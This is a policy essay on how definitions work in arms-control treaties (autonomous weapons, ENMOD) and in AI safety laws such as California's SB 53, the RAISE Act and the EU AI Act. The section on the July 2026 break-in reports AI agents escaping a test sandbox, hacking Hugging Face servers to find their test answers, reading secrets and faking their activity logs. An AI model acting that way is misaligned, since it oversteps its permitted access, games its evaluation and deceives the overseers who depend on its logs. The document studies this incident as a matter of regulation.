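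In April 2018, China gave the expert group a definition under which a weapon had to have five traits to qualify as a lethal autonomous weapon. It had to carry enough force to kill, act without human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It also had to kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets, and learn from its surroundings until its abilities exceeded what people expected.

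An ordinary landmine kills without an operator, its victims cannot switch it off, and it does not distinguish a soldier from a child. TRENDS Research counts mines among the autonomous weapons that already exist. But a mine does not learn, so it fails the Chinese test. A machine that learned as fast as the list requires would probably fail too, because an army has little use for an expensive weapon that it cannot stop and that attacks without regard to targets. American legislators who have proposed bills on superintelligence also fear a machine beyond human control, but they worry that one could arise by accident, and nobody would order one deliberately.

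In 2018, China announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Because it defined these weapons by the five traits, it could support the ban without giving up anything it possessed. In 2022, it used the same traits to define "unacceptable" weapons and proposed to permit others that people could suspend at any time. This was more candid, since China now classed the permitted weapons as autonomous too.

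A weapon may eventually meet the British definition. Language models can now turn a general instruction into a plan and carry out the steps, so if a manufacturer built one into a drone, someone might argue that the drone "understands" intent. A court would then have to decide what understanding is, a question philosophers have not settled. The opening sentence of paragraph 25, which both governments accepted in September, does not mention higher-level intent. It keeps only two of the five Chinese traits, the power to kill and the absence of human intervention.

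### Three weapons and five definitions

The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has fitted to warships since about 1980, finds incoming missiles with its own radar. In automatic mode it fires without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area. When it detects a radar signal of the right type, it dives into the transmitter. In the war in Ukraine, operators steer attack drones by video, and jamming often cuts the link shortly before impact. Some drones carry software that keeps them heading for the target the operator marked, and more advanced software could find a new target.

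| Weapon | UN text, 2026 | US directive | Red Cross | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Inside, if it can also hit crewed targets | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Drone that loses its link and continues to the marked target | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
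| Drone that loses its link and picks a new target | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside |

Navies worry about how these definitions treat the Phalanx gun. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, but later versions of the gun can also fire at aircraft and small boats, which is enough to meet the test in paragraph 25. The American directive counts the gun as autonomous even though its crew can switch it off, but exempts ship defences of this kind from senior review. The Chinese list excludes the gun because the crew can switch it off.

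The Harpy meets the Red Cross definition almost word for word. Its users know the area and the type of signal, but not which radar will be switched on when it arrives. The Harpy also shows why being impossible to stop is a poor sign of advanced autonomy. A munition without a radio link cannot be recalled, and leaving out the link makes it simpler and cheaper.

The drone is the hardest case because the last two rows of the table may describe the same aircraft with different software. If its software can search for new targets, the chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it is always an autonomous weapon. But when its operator has marked one tank, the exclusion for chosen targets suggests that it is not. The chair asked delegates to read the parts of the paragraph together, but that does not settle which prevails. The original version of the US directive addressed the problem through design,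 requiring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be built so that, when communications fail, they do not attack targets that no authorized operator has selected.

The case for the exclusion weakens as more time passes between the operator's decision and the strike. Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland argued that an operator's judgement about a target becomes outdated during the weapon's flight, and Ireland feared that the exclusion would let "problematic systems" escape the rules. Germany also wanted a broad definition, and thought a Brazilian amendment might answer other delegations' worry that excluding fire-and-forget weapons would make the definition too narrow. A drone that hits its marked truck ten seconds after losing the link raises little difficulty, but after forty minutes the truck may be carrying the wounded.

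### Defining first or negotiating first

The argument for defining first is that every obligation in an agreement depends on what the agreement covers, and governments will not promise to give up weapons they cannot identify. In 2017 Russia told the expert group that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion. It acknowledged that states had banned weapons pre-emptively before, but considered autonomous weapons a far wider and more complicated class. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting after the September agreement, Russia still saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions. Russia also thinks that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, so it sees the other side as rushing to ban something useful.

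Governments that want to negotiate now see the demand for a definition as a way of never starting. Ireland called it "futile" to look for a watertight wording before negotiations and doubted that one exists. Bangladesh argued that delay would let technology overtake whatever the experts had agreed, and Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to discuss would solve nothing. Bode et al. (2023) add that without a global framework, states' use of these weapons will shape the rules of war. Protocol IV offers some support for negotiating before the wording is settled, because its drafters were still arguing over the word "specifically" days before they adopted it. But they already had prototypes to consider, and far fewer weapons were at stake.

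By March 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, up from over 40 at the start of that month's session, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the September text incomplete but sufficient to begin negotiations. However, the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations if any state objects.

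The Review Conference in November did not agree to start negotiations on legally binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. On 20 November the conference decided that the experts would continue drafting until 2028 and left it to them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Ziegler (2026) summarizes the result in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

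The group had agreed on a definition eleven weeks earlier and the objections remained, which suggests that the lack of a definition was not what held the talks back. But the agreement may have been possible only because it committed nobody to anything. Turkey joined it on the stated understanding that paragraph 25 was descriptive and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The group does not yet know whether Turkey, Russia or the United States would accept the same words with a prohibition attached.

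## Environmental modification and the threshold of damage

On 10 December 1976 the United Nations General Assembly approved a treaty banning the use of the weather, the sea or the ground as a weapon. The treaty, usually called ENMOD (short for "environmental modification"), came into force in October 1978 and has 78 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The ban depends partly on how much damage a weapon does, and the drafters gave figures for that damage.

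The treaty grew out of the Vietnam War. From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos in Operation Popeye, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and flood the roads that the Viet Cong used (Raczek 2022, *Geoengineering*). The results were negligible, but the idea alarmed the US Senate, which called for an international ban in July 1972. American and Soviet diplomats began talks in 1974 and presented identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1975. By then American officials had concluded that they would lose little by giving up weather weapons.

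### A technique and its effects

Under Article II, a technique counts as environmental modification if it works by "deliberate manipulation of natural processes" and alters how the Earth or outer space behaves, what it is made of or how it is structured. The Earth includes its living things, ground, waters and atmosphere. The definition is functional, and the word "deliberate" adds an element of purpose.

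Article I contains the effects-based half. It forbids military or other hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" when those effects are "the means of" harming another party. The committee that drafted the treaty recorded the meaning of the three adjectives in a set of Understandings, which FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* prints after the articles:

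- "Widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means that people, natural or economic resources, or other assets suffer serious or significant harm or disruption.

Any one of the three is enough. Some AI laws use a similar device, with deaths or dollars in place of square kilometres.

The threshold served a military interest. In 1974 the Pentagon wanted any treaty to leave it free to make fog or rain for tactical purposes, and it proposed nearly the same three adjectives as the threshold. When other delegations asked in April 1976 what the words meant, the American delegate, Mr Martin, gave figures close to those in the Understandings. Several governments tried to remove the threshold, both during the negotiations and at later conferences, but UNODA records that they never reached consensus.

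The Understandings are not part of the treaty, though states have treated them almost as if they were. Argentina refused to accept the draft in 1976, objecting to the articles and to the Understandings about them. When it joined in 1987, it declared that it would read the articles according to the Understandings (United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, 1987).

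The ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) lists two conditions for breaching ENMOD besides using a prohibited kind of technique and crossing the threshold: the use must be hostile, and it must cause destruction, damage or injury to another party. Expected damage does not count, so repeating Operation Popeye, which inspired the treaty, would not breach it if the results were again negligible.

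ENMOD also protects only countries that have joined it. Some delegations wanted to protect every country, but most argued that governments would then have no reason to join. As a result, a party can use environmental modification techniques to flood any of the more than a hundred countries outside the treaty without breaching it. A government can also use these techniques on its own people without breaching ENMOD. The treaty does not forbid developing them either, although the Soviet Union's first draft, in 1974, would have done so.

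### "Or" in one treaty and "and" in the other

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, uses almost the same three adjectives. Article 35 forbids a method of warfare if the attacker intends or should expect it to do "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. The drafting of the two treaties overlapped, but the words have different meanings in each.

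| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Deliberate manipulation of natural processes for a military or hostile use | Any method or means of warfare |
| Threshold | Widespread, long-lasting or severe | Widespread, long-term and severe |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | At least a decade |
| Damage | Must have happened | Enough that the attacker intends or should expect it |
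| Protected | Other parties to the treaty | The natural environment itself, in international armed conflicts |

The Protocol has no agreed figure for how long damage must last. The records of its drafting committee suggest a decade or more, while *Protection of the natural environment in time of armed conflict* (Bouvier, 1991) gives several decades. The drafters thought that even the damage to French battlefields in the First World War would fall below the threshold.

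Suppose two neighbours at war have joined both treaties, and one seeds clouds above the other's main river valley. The river floods 400 square kilometres, which stay under water and silt for five months. The farmers lose one harvest, and the land then recovers. Under ENMOD, the seeding is a deliberate manipulation of rainfall, the use is hostile and the victim is a party. The flood also meets all three damage thresholds, because it covers several hundred square kilometres, lasts longer than a season and seriously harms an economic resource by destroying the harvest. Meeting one threshold is enough, so a flood of only 40 square kilometres would still have qualified by its duration alone.

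Under the Protocol, the area and severity might qualify, but five months is far short of a decade. The damage must meet every threshold to breach Article 35, so the flood does not.

The result reverses if the same army shells a chemical works and, as it foresaw, poisons the valley for thirty years. ENMOD does not apply, because the army attacked a factory and did not manipulate a natural process, but the Protocol probably does. Bouvier considers the two treaties complementary for this reason, but he warned that using identical terms with different meanings could hamper both. The definitions in the Understandings apply only to ENMOD, so a military lawyer cannot assume that "widespread" means the same in the Protocol.

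### The list of earthquakes and tsunamis

The drafters added an Understanding that gives examples of what environmental modification could cause. It lists earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in a region's ecological balance, and changes in weather patterns, including cyclones. It also lists changes in climate, ocean currents, the ozone layer and the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere). No army could produce an earthquake or a cyclone on demand in 1976, and none can now.

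Many readers concluded that ENMOD bans only science-fiction techniques. Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat and writer on disarmament, argued in 1982 that no rational army would cause the listed events, because it could not confine the effects to its enemy. He also thought the threshold left smaller and more usable techniques lawful. Emily Crawford, a scholar of the laws of war, called ENMOD a "toothless tiger" in 2019.

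Yoram Dinstein, another authority on the laws of war, reads the treaty as applying only when an attacker uses a natural process as the weapon. He allows that conventional weapons might qualify in exceptional cases, but his example is an army burning the Amazon rainforests until the global climate changes. Those forests cover more than five million square kilometres, roughly ten thousand times the area that counts as "widespread".

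Part of this agreement comes from writers repeating one source. Richard Falk wrote in 1989 that ENMOD seemed to forbid only techniques beyond rational war-making, citing only a short 1982 commentary by Goldblat. Mark Caggiano cited Falk for a similar point in 1993, and Andy Rich cited Caggiano in 2004.

The negotiating records give a different account of the list. The Soviet draft of 1974 had named burning vegetation, flooding land and altering rivers, which armies had been able to do for centuries. A Canadian study in 1975 included man-made avalanches and landslides. When the joint American and Soviet draft replaced these with earthquakes and cyclones, delegates complained. The West German delegate said the treaty should not give the impression of dealing with science fiction. Sweden's delegate, Mrs Thorsson, warned that the examples made the treaty's threshold look higher than it was.

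Martin replied that the drafters had chosen events that would always breach the ban. Anyone who deliberately caused a tsunami to harm another party would be guilty, regardless of how large an area it affected or how many months the effects lasted. The examples were the worst cases, and the ordinary test still applied to lesser ones. The committee moved the list out of the treaty's text and added a sentence to make clear that it was not exhaustive.

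Neither precaution worked, and the mistake was easy to make because lawyers often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples beside it, and ENMOD's preamble speaks of "new means of warfare". The list also names results, such as earthquakes, while Article II defines techniques, so the list gives readers little help in deciding which methods count. An example close to the threshold, such as a forest burned to starve a region, would have been a better guide than a tsunami. Drafters who ban a technology that doesn't exist yet are especially likely to choose dramatic examples, because fear of the dramatic cases is what led them to negotiate.

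### Herbicides and the broader reading

On a broader reading, ENMOD covers any method of deliberately changing the environment for a hostile purpose, however simple the tools. Plant growth, the flow of a river and the spread of a fire are natural processes, so poisoning a forest or diverting a river can be a "manipulation" of them. The definition excludes accidental damage. Martin told the negotiators that it concerned intended environmental effects and not those "incidental to the use of other weapons". A Dutch delegate, Mr van der Zee, looked for hostile acts that ENMOD would permit and found only small ones, such as making fog or diverting a creek near a border.

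The best evidence for this reading is a 1976 exchange about herbicides. American aircraft had sprayed Agent Orange and similar chemicals over large areas of Vietnamese jungle, using methods much like crop dusting. The British delegate asked whether the treaty would forbid this. Martin answered that it would if the effects were widespread, long-lasting or severe, and that upsetting a region's ecological balance would at least be widespread.

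The parties did not use that answer for sixteen years. The first review conference, in 1984, reaffirmed Article II without saying what it covered. The second met in 1992, after the Gulf War had renewed interest in environmental damage. By then a Dutch diplomat had pointed out that nobody had contested Martin's statement. The 32 delegations present, out of 55 parties, agreed that ENMOD prohibits the hostile use of herbicides that upsets a region's ecological balance and so crosses the threshold. The ICRC now includes this conclusion in its account of the treaty.

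The conclusion is hard to reconcile with Dinstein's test. A herbicide stops plants from growing but does not turn a force of nature against the enemy, and it does not need a technology that was unknown in 1976. Some parties accepted the ban on herbicides while still describing ENMOD as a treaty about future weapons. Canada's delegate pointed out the contradiction and argued that the treaty must cover every technique, whatever the level of technology.

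The Canadian position fits the records better than the "toothless tiger" view does, but the parties have agreed on it only for herbicides. It could also greatly broaden the treaty. China has built military bases on coral reefs in the South China Sea, which killed coral and may have harmed fishing by Vietnam, another party to ENMOD. If stopping coral from growing is a manipulation of natural processes, building a runway on a reef might count as an environmental modification technique. Martin's exclusion of incidental effects probably prevents this, since the coral's death was a side effect of construction.

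The 1992 agreement on herbicides is also weaker evidence of the definition's durability than it seems. Armies had used herbicides before the treaty existed, so the agreement clarified how ENMOD applies to an old method rather than extending it to a new one.

### Burning oil wells and a broken dam

According to the US Department of Defense's postwar *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, Iraqi forces in Kuwait damaged or destroyed 590 oil wellheads in early 1991, setting 508 of them on fire, and released between seven and nine million barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf. Smoke spread over several countries. Workers capped the last well on 6 November, according to a Department of Defense timeline, more than eight months after the fighting ended.

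The damage easily exceeded ENMOD's thresholds for area and duration. Iraq was not a party, so it could not have breached the treaty, but experts still disagreed about whether the definition covered what it had done. Argentina called the destruction a clear-cut example of hostile environmental modification, and at least three other states took a similar view. A conference of experts in Ottawa in July 1991 generally concluded that ENMOD did not apply to acts of this kind, but agreed that Iraq had violated older rules against destroying property without military necessity.

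Even on the broader reading, the answer probably depends on what Iraq was trying to do. The US Department of Defense considered and rejected the idea that the fires were a smokescreen. Iraqi soldiers could have made smoke by opening valves, but they set explosive charges to make the fires as hard as possible to put out. They also left alone the wells on Iraq's side of the shared Rumaila field. If the aim was to ruin Kuwait's property, the smoke was a side effect and the burning was not a deliberate manipulation of the atmosphere. The case for applying ENMOD to the oil in the Gulf is stronger, because Iraq may have meant the slick itself to obstruct ships or foul Saudi Arabia's desalination plants.

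The Protocol would have been no easier to apply. It bound neither side in that war, and the department doubted that the damage was "long-term", which it took to mean lasting for decades. By this measure, some of the worst deliberate wartime pollution in history might have been lawful under both environmental treaties.

Wartime flooding fits the wording of ENMOD better. In June 2023 the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine gave way during the war with Russia. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies responsibility, and both are parties to ENMOD. One estimate puts the area affected at 7,300 square kilometres, more than ten times what "widespread" requires. If Russian forces destroyed the dam to flood the land below, they used moving water as the weapon. That would satisfy Dinstein's test. It would also count as damage by the forces of the environment, which the scholar Adam Roberts distinguishes from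 damage to the environment.

Some commentators nevertheless hold that ENMOD does not cover attacks on dams, because such attacks need no special science and the list does not mention them. They could add that a reservoir is artificial and that releasing its water does not alter a natural process. But South Korea stated when it joined that deliberately changing the natural state of rivers is environmental modification, and a reservoir is part of a river. These commentators seem to rely more on the list than on the definition.

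No government is likely to get an authoritative answer. A party that suspects a breach may complain to the Security Council, where Russia and four other states have a veto. It may also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which can establish facts but cannot vote on matters of substance. No party had lodged a formal complaint by 2024. Colombia's Supreme Court cited ENMOD in 2018, but the case concerned the government's failure to stop deforestation in the Amazon, not a hostile act against another state.

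The parties have shown little interest in repairing the treaty. When the Secretary-General asked them in 2013 whether they wanted a third review conference, fewer than the required ten said yes. ENMOD therefore has almost no practical effect. Nobody has built the earthquake and storm weapons its drafters feared, or applied its definition to the simpler methods it may cover.

### Solar geoengineering and peaceful purposes

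Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away from it. In the most discussed version, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form a haze of reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in the same way. The spraying might also damage the ozone layer and shift rainfall, so a government that cooled its own summers could ruin harvests in other countries.

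Spraying sulphur to lower temperatures is the kind of planetary intervention that the list suggests. In *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, Martin and Moore (2025) have no doubt that it meets the definition of a technique, and its effects could easily be widespread or long-lasting. But they think ENMOD probably does not prohibit it, for two reasons. Article III protects the use of these techniques for peaceful purposes. Article I also requires the effects to be "the means of" damage, which implies that the user wants the harm, whereas a government spraying sulphur would want lower temperatures.

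A country that lost its monsoon could argue that spraying over its repeated objections had become hostile. Martin and Moore call this argument plausible but doubt that reckless disregard for a neighbour is enough to make spraying hostile. Raczek, by contrast, warns that a government could secretly aim to harm a rival while calling its programme peaceful. She reports that Iran has already accused Israel of stealing its water by cloud seeding, and that more than 50 countries have weather modification projects.

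ENMOD's drafters meant to protect peaceful uses, so solar geoengineering is not a loophole in the treaty. But it does show that a ban on hostile use can do little about a technology whose most likely harm is unintended. Raczek wants the parties to agree on a modern meaning of "peaceful" and "hostile". That might help with disguised attacks, but a government that only wanted to cool the planet would still fall outside the ban.

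Campaigners have therefore proposed a separate treaty, an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. By early 2024, more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organisations had backed the call for it, according to *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes solar geoengineering as a set of speculative techniques for reflecting some incoming sunlight back into space to cool the planet. This is a functional definition with a purpose test, like ENMOD's, but the purpose is peaceful.

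Gupta and colleagues set out what governments could choose to ban, from field experiments and equipment development to large-scale use, but do not propose a final text. They look to earlier rules for ways of handling research. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until scientists had studied the risks, but exempted small studies in controlled settings. A 2008 resolution against fertilising the ocean, a proposed way to absorb carbon dioxide, exempts "legitimate scientific research". Neither rule depends on whether the activity is hostile, but both require someone to decide which experiments are small or legitimate.

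The description by Gupta and colleagues would cover sulphur particles, brighter sea clouds and mirrors in orbit, whatever the design, but it would miss at least one method with the same aim. Some scientists have suggested thinning the high, wispy clouds that trap heat, which would cool the Earth by letting more heat escape rather than by reflecting sunlight. Australian universities have been testing a salt spray that reflects sunlight over the Great Barrier Reef. The spray uses a technique that the campaigners want to ban, but a purpose test limited to cooling the planet would leave it out because its purpose is to save a reef.

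Martin and Moore quote a broader definition, which describes geoengineering as "deliberate large-scale manipulation of the planetary environment to counteract anthropogenic climate change". This would cover the thinning of high clouds, and also the reef project if that project counts as large-scale, but the definition gives no figure for scale.

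## AI laws that define their subject by possible harm

ENMOD applies only after the damage has happened. That is too late for legislators who fear that an AI model could one day kill hundreds of people, so recent AI laws adapt the effects-based definition. They describe a harm of a certain size and give developers duties about the risk of that harm, which apply before it happens. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to look for the risk and publish how they do it. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risk.

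The two state laws grew out of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which never took effect. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an early version tested whether a developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a "hazardous capability", such as enabling a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. Proving that a model lacks an ability is very hard, and the final bill replaced this test with a definition of "critical harm", mainly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from listed causes. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against such harm and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

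Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

### "Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk"

The central term in the new law, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), is "catastrophic risk". It means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. (A frontier model is one trained with more than a set amount of computation.) The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

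- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the large harm and the listed conduct, which readers easily miss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the harm and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would present a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, it would do so only if more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage were foreseeable.

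New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally used different wording from California's law. Its "critical harm" started at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A one-in-twenty chance of disaster is foreseeable and material, but hardly probable. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

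The EU AI Act uses a vaguer term, "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or basic rights, the security of the public or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the products that other firms build on the model.

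| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | A "significant impact", with no figure |
| Causes | A list, plus other harms "of comparable severity" | Three, with no catch-all | Any, if tied to high-impact capabilities |
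| Link to the model | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | Effects that can spread at scale |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; do not release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, assess, report | Assess and mitigate |

### How the parts work

The statutes give no calculation for the figure of 50, and New York halved its own to match California's. In practice, the words "single incident" may matter more. Suppose AI agents defraud 200,000 people of $6,000 each over three months. The loss is $1.2 billion, but SB 53 does not define an incident, so a lawyer could argue that this was one incident or 200,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a House draft of June 2026 left out "single incident". Falling share prices do not count towards the billion dollars, though they may well be the first measurable loss after an AI accident.

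SB 53's list of causes excludes some large accidents. If a frontier model that sets drug doses for a hospital chain made an error and killed 60 patients, it would not have made a weapon, launched a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control. The deaths would not be murder either, because murder requires a guilty state of mind. SB 1047 would probably have covered the case, because it included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence as well as harms of comparable severity. It also covered a model that gave a human hacker precise instructions for attacking a power grid. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover an attack that a criminal closely supervised.

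"Materially contribute" is a looser link than causation, since a developer's model need not be the only or even the main cause of the deaths. SB 53 narrows the link by excluding information that anyone could find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". A model that repeats a textbook's account of a toxin adds nothing to the risk, but one that combines forty published papers into a working procedure probably adds some, even though each fact is public.

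A court would normally judge what is "foreseeable" by what a reasonable developer should have expected. But under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgment, and often the only one. It sets the thresholds for deciding whether its own model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the rule against misleading statements exempts those it made reasonably and in good faith. SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year.

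### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models found flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandbox and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

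The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, both of which are conduct listed in SB 53. But the harm was far too small to meet the law's threshold, since nobody died and the losses appear to have been well under a billion dollars.

Developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term with its own definition. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control are two kinds, but they count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security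 Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the fourth kind could apply, and they doubt that the agents met all of its conditions.

Later evidence has weakened some of Arnold and Llerena's doubts. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reads the exclusion for tests as covering OpenAI's evaluation. But OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not to test whether models would deceive the company, so Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better.

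Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the actual damage was so far from mass casualties. There is a fair argument that it was met, since its wording concerns risk, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" about agents that get round technical controls. The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

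Legislators left this gap deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to answer the bill's opponents, including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Before July, SB 53 did require OpenAI to publish a framework that covered internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and to send the state regular confidential summaries of its assessments. OpenAI did not have to publish a report on the research model, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others.

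The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and it would have changed little if it had been. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days California allows, but it covers the same four kinds of incident.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right. Its reporting rule applied to a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", and to a model acting on its own in ways no user requested. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but the rule did not require anyone to have been hurt. The bill's strictest duties, to assess a model before use and to avoid unreasonably risky use, would not have helped because they exempted "training or reasonable evaluation". The duties to secure a model and be able to shut it down, however, began before training.

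### The European research exemption

Offensive hacking and loss of control are clearly the kind of danger that "systemic risk" describes, and the AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties that would exclude the July incident. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use.

But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers such tests. The argument is strong for the research model, which OpenAI was testing and had no plan to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if that model was already on the European market.

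The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. OpenAI's test may not meet that definition, even though its AI agent got into another company's servers, because OpenAI intended a laboratory test and lost control of it. If the exemption applies, a developer that ran a planned trial on a partner's servers would have more duties than one whose models broke into an unrelated company's servers.

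Even without the exemption, the Act's duty to report "serious incidents" would not obviously apply to stolen code and credentials, although it might apply to a leak of personal data. The term "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### Whether anyone can calculate the risk

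A $1 billion threshold is a precise number, but nobody can work out the chance that a new model will cross it, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects to a proposed federal framework because there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even weapons-related capability. As an example from ordinary computer security, it cites a law on reporting critical cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

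A developer can comply with SB 53 without calculating the probability of harm. It has to state which thresholds it uses, test its models against them, publish summaries and follow its own framework. Building owners can likewise inspect for fire hazards without knowing the probability of a fire. This reasoning works well for the framework, though the law leaves a company free to set itself easy thresholds.

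Defining the subject by possible harm fails for incident reports. A developer must report deception only if the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so someone has to judge the risk before the state learns of the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to provide the information needed to make that judgment. They propose that companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safeguards.

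The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow rule to Mission Local, saying the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every security breach. Models cheat on tests so often that a rule covering every evasion might overwhelm the office with reports. Arnold and Llerena would address this by keeping most reports short and letting companies file them periodically, which seems workable.

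OpenAI has proposed a narrower fix. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches the Hugging Face break-in, but it may be too narrow. It would not cover an agent that wiped a stranger's servers without reading them, or one that took over its developer's own systems.

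Newsom's office responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". The statute requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of its definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which excluded the July hack.

### The federal bills

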